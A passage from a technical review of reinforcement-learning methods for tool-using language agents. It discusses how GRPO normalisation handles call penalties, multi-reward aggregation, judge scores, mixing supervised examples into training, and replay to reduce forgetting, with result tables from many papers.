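| Then GRPO, full reward | 77.0%, 10.9 | 32.8%, 47.2 | 69.9%, 20.1 | 27.8%, 19.5 |
| Then GRPO, no comparison with the cheapest success | 78.0%, 15.5 | 33.9%, 74.1 | 64.1%, 25.4 | 28.3%, 31.1 |
| Then GRPO, no correctness gate | 44.0%, 1.4 | 0.7%, 0.2 | 13.6%, 0.1 | 12.4%, 1.2 |

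Reinforcement learning raised the number of tool calls on every benchmark when the comparison was left out, but lowered it when the comparison was included. With the comparison, accuracy fell by about a point or less on three benchmarks and rose by almost six points on GAIA. Removing the gate made the agent nearly stop using tools. In a second model, Tongyi-DeepResearch, supervised training and reinforcement learning together cut calls on GAIA from 20.6 to 10.6 and raised accuracy from 68.2 to 70.9 percent. Xie and colleagues averaged three evaluations of each model, which does not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

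The successful attempt that used the fewest resources is a demanding standard for an agent with habits learned from supervised examples. Xie and colleagues count repeatedly checking established facts as waste. If the supervised examples taught the agent to confirm an answer with a second search, this reward would train it to stop doing so, unless the second search often corrected a mistake.

### A standard that keeps tightening

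OTC-PO, an earlier method, also rewards correct answers that need fewer calls. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) report in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* that it cut tool calls by up to 68.3 percent with comparable accuracy on question-answering benchmarks. They built versions on both PPO and GRPO. According to Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) in *CARE-PO*, OTC-PO uses the same standard as SlimSearcher: the fewest calls in any correct rollout of the group.

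That standard changes as the agent changes. While the shortest successful rollout takes six calls, a six-call rollout keeps its full reward. Once some rollout succeeds with four, SlimSearcher's formula gives a six-call rollout only 0.76. The pressure to make fewer calls continues as long as the agent occasionally succeeds with fewer, even if only by luck.

Ye and colleagues reimplemented OTC-PO and trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. In the run with 27 billion parameters, the average number of calls per rollout fell to 0.01 after update 300. The two smaller models did not collapse in this way. Their own method, CARE-PO, fixes a budget for each task before training. Another model reduces a known successful session to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the budget $B$. The reward for a correct answer is then

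$$1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big), \qquad u = \frac{\text{calls}}{B} + \text{share of required evidence missing}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the price of a call and repeated calls count twice. A rollout that makes no calls has all its evidence missing, so $u = 1$, the same as for a rollout that spends its whole budget and finds everything. Skipping the research therefore saves nothing. A tag in the prompt sets $\gamma$ higher or lower, which lets the user choose between low and high effort. The table gives success rates and average calls on GAIA.

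| Model size | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.3 | 28.1%, 4.1 | 31.9%, 5.0 | 31.9%, 7.6 |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.3 | 40.6%, 5.0 | 39.8%, 3.4 | 43.8%, 4.4 |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.7 | 52.1%, 5.6 | 57.4%, 5.2 | 54.7%, 6.1 |

The 27B figure for OTC-PO comes from a checkpoint before the collapse. On GAIA, OTC-PO roughly halved the number of calls without lowering accuracy. Accuracy did fall on shorter questions. On HotpotQA, where most questions need two searches, the 4B model's calls fell from 2.9 to 0.8 and its success rate from 45.2 to 30.6 percent. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) also found that OTC methods made tool use more efficient but answers less accurate than the paper's own reward based on call counts did.

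CARE-PO did not collapse at any model size, although at 9B it too lost accuracy on all four sets of shorter questions. The comparison does not show that the fixed budget prevented the collapse, because CARE-PO also rewards gathered evidence and adds the known successful session to every group.

### How the size of a penalty disappears

GRPO makes a comparison of its own, whatever the reward. In the previous section, the only successful rollout in a group had the same advantage however large its reward. The same calculation applies to a penalty. If one of $G$ rollouts incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ and the rest score 0, the penalised rollout has an advantage of

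$$\frac{-\lambda + \lambda/G}{\lambda\sqrt{G-1}/G} = -\sqrt{G-1}$$

The penalty $\lambda$ cancels out. In a group of eight:

| Penalty | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the penalised rollout | Advantage of each other rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.125 | 0.331 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 10 | −1.25 | 3.31 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

A developer who raises a penalty tenfold because the agent keeps breaking a rule may therefore change nothing.

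Che and colleagues derived this result for their abstention rule, described in an earlier section, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. When a model abstains so often that a group of $G$ attempts contains at most one answer, a right answer has an advantage of $+\sqrt{G-1}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{G-1}$. Training then favours answering whenever the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right, whatever the value of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 4.5$, the rule was meant to require 82 percent. Training therefore encourages guesses that the penalty was meant to prevent, those with between a 50 and 82 percent chance of being right.

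The result stops holding when groups regularly contain several answers, some right and some wrong, because the size of the penalty then affects how the scores compare. Che and colleagues estimate that this happens at an answer rate of about $1/G$, or 12.5 percent in groups of eight. They tested this by training a small component on top of a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 lowered this rate by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4. The result also fails for methods that subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, such as RLOO and Dr. GRPO, where penalties of 1 and 10 give advantages of −0.875 and −8.75.

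Normalisation also weakens the limit that SlimSearcher places on its penalty. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct and equally long, seven with 10 calls and one with 11. The extra call lowers that rollout's reward only from 1 to 0.95, but its advantage is −2.65, the same as for a single wrong answer in a group of eight. If four of the eight rollouts were wrong, the correct rollout with the extra call would have an advantage of 0.92, against 1.02 for the other correct ones. The pressure to save calls is therefore strongest on questions that the agent always answers correctly, which is sensible, but the penalty there is out of proportion to a difference of one call.

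### Silent groups

When all the rollouts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero. If all eight rollouts break the same rule, subtracting the mean removes the penalty. An agent that breaks a rule in 99 percent of its rollouts does so in all eight about 92 percent of the time, so the penalty affects only about 8 percent of groups. Similarly, if tool use collapses and no rollout calls a tool, neither a penalty nor a bonus for tool calls changes the advantages.

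Some trainers, including DAPO, discard silent groups and sample new ones until the batch is full. This makes each update more informative but uses more rollouts. Che and colleagues proved that resampling leaves the expected effect of the reward per rollout unchanged, so it can't repair a collapse into abstention. If a model answers 0.1 percent of the time, only about one in 125 groups of eight contains an answer, so the trainer must generate about 125 times as many rollouts for each update. The KL penalty acts once per update, so its effect per rollout shrinks by the same factor.

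Supervised training can make an agent so consistent that all its attempts at a task get the same score, and comparing them then gives no learning signal. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower limit on how often this happens. If the agent has a 99.5 percent chance of taking each demonstrated step in a ten-step task, all eight rollouts follow the demonstration exactly at least 67 percent of the time ($0.995^{80} = 0.67$).

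Their remedy is to deliberately vary the attempts within each group. In the supervised stage, the model learns from both successful and failed sessions, each with a marker in the prompt for high or low reward. During reinforcement learning, the trainer picks a marker at random for each rollout, so a group usually contains both markers. Suppose the agent succeeds 98 percent of the time with the high marker and 10 percent with the low one. If groups of eight used only the high marker, all eight attempts would succeed or all would fail in 85 percent of groups, and the reward would give no learning signal. If both markers were equally likely, this would happen in fewer than 1 percent of groups. After training, the developer always uses the high marker.

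Zhong and colleagues tested this on the multi-turn tasks in BFCL.

| Supervised stage | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | GRPO | 48.8% | 35.0% |
| Ordinary | GRPO with markers | 46.3% | 35.0% |
| Good and bad sessions, with markers | GRPO | 73.8% | 46.3% |
| Good and bad sessions, with markers | GRPO with markers | 85.0% | 48.8% |

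Most of the improvement came from the change in supervised data. Using markers during reinforcement learning added 11.3 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. The scores by category imply a test set of only 80 tasks, so those gains amount to nine tasks for Qwen and two for Llama.

The training logs only weakly support the explanation based on silent groups. Late in training, the gap between the highest and lowest advantage in a group averaged 3.58 with the full method and 3.22 with ordinary supervised training and GRPO. If most groups under ordinary training had been silent, their average gap should have been much lower. Seeing failed sessions during the supervised stage may have helped the model in other ways, such as by teaching it to tell good tool calls from bad ones.

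### Several rewards in one sum

Most recipes add their rewards together before GRPO normalises the total, so one reward can change the effect of another. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct and earn 1, the other four are wrong and earn 0, and one of the correct ones also breaks a rule. The table shows the advantages for three penalty sizes, then for a method that normalises correctness and the penalty separately before adding them.

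| How the rewards are combined | Right, rule kept | Right, rule broken | Wrong, rule kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, penalty of 0.1 | +1.05 | +0.84 | −1.00 |
| Sum, penalty of 1 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Sum, penalty of 10 | +0.56 | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Separate, equal weights | +1.38 | −1.65 | −0.62 |
| Separate, weight of 0.1 on the penalty | +1.04 | +0.74 | −0.96 |

A penalty of 10 for breaking the rule raises the standard deviation so much that correctness has little effect on the scores, and training reinforces wrong answers. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes the general problem, in which a reward with a large scale dominates the denominator shared by all the rewards.

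*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, proposes the separate normalisation in the last two rows. The method normalises each reward within the group, adds the results using chosen weights, and rescales the total across the batch, a step the table leaves out. Multiplying a penalty by ten then has no effect in any group, and only the penalty's weight matters. This makes priorities easier to set, but the developer still has to set them, because with equal weights one rare violation pushes a right answer below the wrong ones.

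Liu and colleagues argue that summing rewards before normalising also hides useful distinctions. With two rollouts and two rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 whether the better rollout leads by one point or two. Normalising each reward separately doubles these advantages when the better rollout wins on both rewards. However, one of their examples is wrong. They suggest that three rollouts with equal totals would no longer get zero advantages if they earned 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. The normalised scores are 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 and −0.71, −0.71, 1.41, which still add up to zero for each rollout when the rewards are weighted equally.

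They tested the method using the tool-calling data of Qian and colleagues, along with that group's rewards for correct calls and correct format. They did five training runs for each setting, and the table gives averages on BFCL.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0.0% |
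| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Separate normalisation | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Separate normalisation | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The gains are modest. Removing the division could restore the size of a penalty, but in this experiment the model then failed to learn the format at all (second row).

Separate normalisation also worked well in mathematics experiments without tools, when a seven-billion-parameter model earned a bonus for short answers only if they were correct. Accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, was 57.7 percent with separate normalisation and 53.3 percent with GRPO. When incorrect answers could also earn the bonus, lowering its weight had little effect until the weight fell to a quarter.

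### Admitting a judge's score

A developer may also want to reward good reasoning, which usually means relying on another model's judgement. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AWPO*, limit how much this less reliable score can affect training. They calculate one advantage from rule-based rewards for format and correct calls, $A_{\text{out}}$, and another from those rewards plus the judge's score, $A_{\text{mix}}$. They then combine the two:

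$$A = (1-w)A_{\text{out}} + wA_{\text{mix}}, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{mix}}}{\sigma_{\text{out}}+\sigma_{\text{mix}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{mix}}$ are the standard deviations of the rule-based and mixed rewards within the group. If $\sigma_{\text{out}} = 0.05$ and $\sigma_{\text{mix}} = 0.15$, the mixed advantage gets a weight of $w = 0.75$. AWPO drops the mixed advantage when the group's rule-based score has already reached its peak, or when $w$ exceeds a cap meant to limit the judge's errors. It also gives more weight to tasks of medium difficulty and clips updates more tightly when it relies more on the judge.

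The cap conflicts with the aim of helping silent groups, those whose rule-based rewards are all the same. In such a group, $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ is zero and $w$ is almost exactly 1, so any cap noticeably below 1 excludes the judge and leaves the group silent. The method can help nearly silent groups, but it helps fully silent ones only if the cap is so close to 1 that it has little effect.

The table gives accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks for Qwen3 models.

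| Model size | Before training | GRPO, rule-based rewards | AWPO, mixed advantage only | AWPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 8.6% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| 4B | 48.0% | 41.6% | 48.1% | 52.1% |
| 8B | 33.0% | 36.0% | 38.1% | 40.5% |

Combining the two advantages added two to four points over using the mixed one alone. At 4B, the extra weight on medium-difficulty tasks mattered more, since accuracy fell to 44.6 percent without it. Ordinary GRPO made the same model worse than supervised training had left it, lowering multi-turn accuracy from 48.3 to 40.4 percent. Lin and colleagues give one figure per setting, without repeated training runs.

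### When separate normalisation failed

Verma tried a similar idea on the search agent described in the previous section, normalising several reward channels separately. None of the four versions did better than the gated sum. The first, which used all five parts of the agent's reward, failed. The second crashed, the third ran out of memory near update 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about update 250.

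The failure comes from rewards that oppose each other, as F1 and a penalty for searching do. Verma attributes it to correlation between the rewards, because an agent that searches more tends to answer better, ground its answers better and cost more. Correlation alone is not enough to explain it, since positively correlated rewards strengthen each other's influence on the total (*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, 2026).

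Suppose F1 has a correlation of 0.5 with the grounding bonus and −0.5 with each of the three penalty terms. With equal weights, its covariance with the total is $1 + 0.5 - 3\times 0.5 = 0$. Rollouts with better answers would then have no higher total, on average, than rollouts with worse answers. This fits Verma's diagnosis that the F1 signal became diluted, although Verma does not report the correlations. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes the same objection more generally, arguing that conflicting rewards are still added together after separate normalisation, so their gradients can still interfere.

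The NVIDIA and Verma results come from very different conditions. Liu and colleagues used two rewards that rarely conflict, checked each tool call against a reference and, over five runs, compared their method with a plain sum of the rewards. Verma's agent searched over several turns and had three penalties that could work against accuracy, and Verma compared the method with a reward that already had a correctness gate. Verma's runs were few and partly unfinished, so they are weak evidence against the method. The results support separate normalisation for a small number of compatible rewards, but its value for call penalties remains in doubt.

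An experiment with conflicting rewards adds to that doubt. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) rewarded agents both for correct answers and for making fewer tool calls. The paper's own method gives correctness priority. GRPO and NVIDIA's method could both cut calls more sharply than this method, but their accuracy was lower or less stable.

A developer can check for these problems before training by sampling groups of rollouts from the supervised checkpoint and scoring them under the planned reward. The developer can then calculate the share of silent groups, the correlation between accuracy and each penalty, and the average advantage of right answers and of wrong ones. If wrong answers that follow the rules have a positive average advantage, the penalty needs a lower weight or a correctness gate.

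## Does mixing supervised examples into reinforcement learning preserve what they taught?

Some conduct is easier to show than to write into a reward, and the supervised examples already show it. A mixed-data objective keeps training the agent on stored examples during reinforcement learning:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised loss from the first section, calculated on a fresh batch of example sessions at each update, and $\mu$ is its weight.

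A KL penalty compares the agent with a reference policy on text the agent has just written, and only for the tasks in the reinforcement-learning set. The supervised term raises the probability of text the developer has chosen, which can cover situations absent from the reinforcement-learning tasks, such as harmful requests or a broken tool with no substitute. The developer can also leave out faulty examples, whereas a KL penalty protects the checkpoint's faults along with its good habits. However, the supervised term does not directly protect habits missing from the examples.

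The two methods also differ in how strongly they counteract the loss of a habit. Suppose that calling a tool lowers the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points, and that the stored examples and the reference policy both call it half the time. If the agent calls the tool with probability $p$, the reward changes the tool call's score by $-0.3\,p(1-p)$ and the supervised term changes it by $\mu(0.5-p)$, so training settles where the two cancel out.

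| Coefficient ($\mu$ or $\beta$) | Final tool use with a supervised term | Final tool use with the usual KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 4.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.6% | Practically zero |

The supervised term pushes the agent towards tool calls more strongly as they become rare, while the usual KL penalty does not. GRPO's k3 penalty has the same average push as the supervised term, but it depends on the agent sampling a tool call. Stored examples supply tool calls at every update, and no single example pushes with a strength above 1. Even so, with a weight of 0.01, the agent keeps very little of a habit that lowers reward this much. The calculation assumes that the agent makes the same decision on every question, and it leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

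Stored examples are also limited in long tasks because they only cover situations that the demonstrator reached, and an agent that has changed how it searches will reach different ones. Training the agent on its own rollouts with a teacher model, the subject of the next section, avoids this mismatch.

### From InstructGPT to Kimi K2

OpenAI used an objective of this kind in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The extra data were not supervised demonstrations but ordinary text from GPT-3's original training:

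$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for every rollout. It added the pretraining term because PPO had lowered the model's scores on standard language tests despite the KL penalty. The table shows this for the largest model (175 billion parameters) when the prompt included a few solved examples.

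| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised training | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

OpenAI also tried to repair the damage with a stronger KL penalty on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The reference was the original GPT-3, which still had the lost skills. Raising the KL coefficient to 2.0, a hundred times the default, did not fully restore performance on SQuADv2 or DROP, and it sharply lowered the reward. Training on pretraining text as well, with a suitable weight, restored performance on both with little loss of reward. This is good evidence that chosen data can preserve something a KL penalty cannot, although here it preserved general language skill.

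In the same experiments, mixing in pretraining text made the models less truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. At 1.3 billion parameters, PPO raised the share of true answers from GPT-3's 31.2 percent to 54.6 percent, but adding pretraining text lowered it to 29.7 percent. The drop was much smaller at 175 billion parameters, from 75.5 to 71.2 percent. Web text contains many misconceptions, so the extra data may have restored some of them along with the reading skills.

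In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI adapted the idea for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters built for tool use. Its supervised stage included tool-use sessions, many in simulated environments, and another model had checked these sessions for success. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot added a loss on hand-selected, high-quality samples to keep the model from forgetting them and from overfitting to the limited set of reinforcement-learning tasks. Moonshot kept OpenAI's name for this loss, PTX, although OpenAI had used raw pretraining text.

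The rest of Kimi K2's objective gives this term more importance than it might seem to have. For each rollout, training minimises

$$\Big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x) - \tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward for the task and $\tau$ limits how far each update moves the policy. The comparison is with the previous policy, which itself moves as training continues, so it cannot hold the model near its supervised checkpoint. The hand-selected samples are the only fixed anchor in the objective. Moonshot credits them with substantially better generalisation across domains, but its account of the term gives no figures for the gain, no weight and no indication of how many samples involve tools.

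### How newer methods set the weight

Most recent methods that mix supervised examples into reinforcement learning aim to teach a model new skills from a stronger model's solutions, rather than preserve what it has already learned. They use a single stage in place of supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. Their rules for weighting the examples suit that aim, and some would do little to help an agent keep the good habits it already has.

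CHORD, the method in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025), changes the weight on a schedule:

$$L = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The value of $\mu$ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps and then stays there, so the supervised loss starts with nine times the weight of the reinforcement-learning loss and ends with about a twentieth of it. In the experiments, a fixed $\mu$ sometimes did no better than reinforcement learning alone. The schedule is poorly suited to retention because it gives the examples the least weight late in training, when drift has had the most time to build up.

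CHORD can also multiply the loss on each example token by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for that token. This stops very improbable tokens from disrupting training. But if the trainer treats the multiplier as a constant, the push towards a demonstrated tool call becomes $p(1-p)^2$, which is 0.125 when the agent calls a tool half the time and 0.001 when it calls one in a thousand times. The supervised term therefore weakens as tool calls become rare, just as the usual KL penalty does.

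The same paper found that imitating an expert's verbose reasoning helps with mathematics but can hurt tool use. A developer who mixes in full sessions to preserve one habit also trains the agent to copy everything else in them.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, tie the weight to the policy's entropy $H$:

$$w_{\text{SFT}} = 0.5\,e^{-H}$$

SRFT's weight on the supervised loss is 0.18 at an entropy of 1 and 0.35 at an entropy of 0.35, and it approaches 0.5 as entropy falls to zero. Supervision therefore gets stronger as reinforcement learning narrows the policy, which is the opposite of CHORD's schedule. This suits retention better, because an agent that has lost a supervised behaviour often gives its replacement a very high probability. SRFT also adds the demonstrations to the GRPO group as if they were rollouts, and gives the model's own correct answers a weight of $0.1\,e^{H}$.

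When Fu and colleagues replaced $w_{\text{SFT}}$, their entropy-based weight on the demonstrations, with a constant 1.0, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 59.1 to 55.1 percent. They take this as support for adjusting the weight by entropy, but their formula never gives a weight above 0.5, so the change also at least doubled the influence of the demonstrations. A constant of about 0.3 would have been a fairer comparison.

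Two more methods appear in a critical comparison by Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*. HPT uses a switch. If $P$ is the share of a task's rollouts that succeed, the loss is

$$L = \mathbf{1}[P=0]\,L_{\text{SFT}} + \mathbf{1}[P>0]\,L_{\text{RL}}$$

The model trains on the demonstration only when every attempt has failed. This is an efficient way to learn hard problems, but it would not protect a habit on tasks the agent can solve without it. If an agent answers a question correctly in 60 percent of attempts without calling a tool, all eight rollouts fail less than 0.1 percent of the time, so the agent would almost never train on the examples that call one.

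Prefix sampling, the method behind Prefix-RFT, starts a rollout with the first $k$ tokens of a demonstration $y^*$ and lets the model finish it:

$$y = (y^*_{1:k},\,\hat y), \qquad \hat y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,y^*_{1:k})$$

The hybrid then joins the policy update. On the chart question from the first section, the prefix might include the call to Code and its output. Whether training reinforces that opening still depends on the reward. If the hybrid and the agent's direct answers are all correct, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the demonstration.

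### Bugs in the comparison

Most of the published evidence for mixed-data methods came from comparisons in which they outperformed supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin and colleagues found that two software errors had weakened the supervised models in many of those comparisons.

The more serious error was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models on many processors. When a batch is too large for memory, such software splits it into parts, adds up their gradients and then updates the model. If the developer had moved the optimiser to main memory to save GPU memory, DeepSpeed passed on the gradient from the first part but silently dropped those from the intermediate parts. The error entered the code in September 2024 and affected several popular training packages built on it.

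The smaller error was that some packages averaged the loss within each part of a batch and then averaged those averages. Suppose one part has 100 trainable tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 900 with an average loss of 1. The correct average is 1.1, but the faulty method gives 1.5, because each token in the short part counts nine times as much as one in the long part. This could badly affect training on tool-use data, since direct answers are short and tool sessions are long.

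Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Supervised training with both errors gave an average score of 48.3 on six benchmarks. Fixing the DeepSpeed optimiser error raised the average to 53.4, and fixing both errors raised it to 54.0. The mixed methods ran on software without the DeepSpeed error, so the error lowered only the scores of the models they were compared with. SRFT's comparison model had a different problem, a learning rate ten times lower than in the other studies.

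The next table compares the corrected two-stage pipeline with five mixed methods. LUFFY adds expert solutions to the GRPO group, and ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with supervised training on problems the model could not solve. The two mathematics columns use slightly different sets of benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics |
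|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |

The two-stage pipeline beat the best mixed method in mathematics by 3.8 points with Qwen and 22.2 with Llama. A version of the pipeline with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning scored 55.6 in mathematics with Qwen while using less computation than LUFFY or ReLIFT, so extra computation does not explain the result. SRFT kept its lead on questions from other subjects.

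A plausible explanation for Llama's large gap is that it had little earlier training in mathematical reasoning, so in a mixed method nearly all its early rollouts failed and gave GRPO almost no learning signal. After a separate supervised stage, it began reinforcement learning with about 60 percent of its rollouts correct, while with LUFFY and ReLIFT that share never passed 30 percent.

The comparison is less even than it looks. Limozin and colleagues ran their own pipeline three times. Of the other methods, they retrained only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and took the remaining scores from the original papers. Their LUFFY run with Qwen scored 3.8 points below the published result in mathematics. The Llama scores for SRFT, HPT and Prefix-RFT come from experiments with a simpler prompt. They did not include CHORD, although they list it among the methods whose baselines may need checking.

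These scores are for reasoning without tools, and they measure how well each method taught mathematics, not whether a model kept its earlier behaviour. The one observation about style suggests drift. After supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, Qwen's responses averaged about 5,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning cut this to about 3,700 while accuracy rose, so losing some of the demonstrated length was probably an improvement.

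The mixed methods all started from models without a proper supervised stage, so the experiment most relevant to a developer who already has a supervised agent is missing. Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that adding supervised examples to reinforcement learning after such a stage might still help, but they did not test it.

### Forgetting on a fixed set of tasks

Another line of work also includes examples in the loss to prevent forgetting, but takes them from the model's own successes. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied models that lose the ability to solve problems while still training on the same set. They call this endogenous forgetting because the learning process causes it, rather than a change of dataset.

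The set of problems stays fixed, but what the model learns from it changes as the model improves. Its solutions to each problem change, and so do the problems that produce silent groups, from which it learns nothing. A model can therefore train for a long time on data that does little to preserve its earlier solutions.

To measure the effect, Shen and colleagues estimated the probability $m(q,t)$ of solving each test problem $q$ at checkpoint $t$. With $m^*(q,t)$ as the best value up to that point, they defined two averages over all problems:

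$$\text{attained gain} = \mathbb{E}_q[m^*(q,t) - m(q,0)], \qquad \text{unrecovered loss} = \mathbb{E}_q[m^*(q,t) - m(q,t)]$$

The attained gain minus the unrecovered loss is the net change in accuracy. Suppose one problem's success rate goes from 20 to 80 percent and then falls to 50, while another's stays at 40 and then rises to 70. Average accuracy rises from 30 to 60 percent, which looks like steady progress. But averaged over the two problems, the attained gain is 45 points and the unrecovered loss is 15, all of it from the first problem. Sampling noise inflates both figures, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. To check for this, the researchers also chose the best checkpoint with half the samples and measured it with the other half.

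They then isolated the effect of training order. They ran GRPO in six combinations of model and task, and saved every rollout with a positive advantage. Next, they gave two copies of the starting model one pass of supervised training on these rollouts, one in the order GRPO had produced them and the other in random order. The data and settings were otherwise identical. The table gives three of the six results, with the original order first in each pair.

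| Task and model | Final accuracy (%) | Attained gain (points) | Unrecovered loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0 / 47.9 | 54.0 / 48.6 | 9.5 / 7.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.2 / 26.0 | 15.6 / 14.0 | 7.9 / 3.6 |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 57.0 | 41.8 / 37.5 | 12.4 / 4.3 |

In all six cases, the original order produced both a larger gain and a larger loss, and final accuracy was lower in four of them. When the researchers repeated the experiment and also kept successes from problems that every rollout had solved, the original order still caused more loss in every case. The removal of mastered problems from training is therefore not the only cause of forgetting.

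The result qualifies the earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that models forget less when they learn from their own recent text. Both copies learned from text that the same GRPO run had produced, yet one forgot up to three times as much as the other. However, the experiment leaves out part of GRPO, since neither copy learned from failed rollouts.

### Replaying earlier successes

Shuffling is impossible in a live run because the later rollouts do not exist yet. Shen and colleagues therefore stored successful rollouts and mixed some of them into each update, a method called replay. The objective becomes

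$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,y)\sim M}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $M$ is the store of successes and $\lambda$ was 0.1. This is a mixed-data objective in which the model writes the examples during training.

To focus replay on problems that the model has solved but may stop solving, the trainer chooses problems in proportion to $(1-\tilde p)\,c$. Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate the last time the model attempted the problem, and $c$ drops to 0 after a replay and rises back to 1 over one pass through the data. A problem that the model last solved 25 percent of the time and replayed half a pass ago gets a weight of $0.75\times 0.5 = 0.375$. One that it last solved 90 percent of the time and has never replayed gets a weight of 0.1.

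Shen and colleagues compared replay with a version of GRPO that had no KL penalty and did not divide by the standard deviation. In each pair of results, the one without replay comes first.

| Task and model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Attained gain (points) | Unrecovered loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 23.7 | 34.4 / 41.3 | 28.2 / 22.1 | 17.5 / 4.5 |
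| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5 | 93.4 / 96.6 | 92.6 / 92.6 | 5.7 / 2.4 |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | 23.8 | 60.5 / 59.6 | 45.8 / 42.4 | 9.1 / 6.6 |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.4 | 31.8 / 58.6 | 31.5 / 59.9 | 0.2 / 1.7 |

In the first row, ordinary training at some point raised success rates by an average of 28.2 points but lost 17.5 of those points by the end. Training with replay gained less but kept most of its gains, so its final accuracy was 6.9 points higher than that of ordinary training. Across eight combinations of model and task, replay reduced unrecovered loss in seven and raised accuracy in seven.

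Letter arithmetic, in which the model works out which digit each letter stands for, was the exception, because ordinary training did not recover what the model lost. Performance under ordinary training barely improved after 150 steps, so there was little to lose. But the model had stopped producing correct answers to some problems it once solved, which left GRPO with no successes to reinforce. Replay restored those solutions. A supervised term could help a tool-using agent in the same way, by training it on tool calls that it no longer samples.

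Replay also preserved variety. Qwen3-8B initially solved 77.3 percent of the mathematics problems at least once in 64 attempts. This fell to 68.8 percent with ordinary training, but only to 75.5 percent with replay.

#### Compared with a KL penalty

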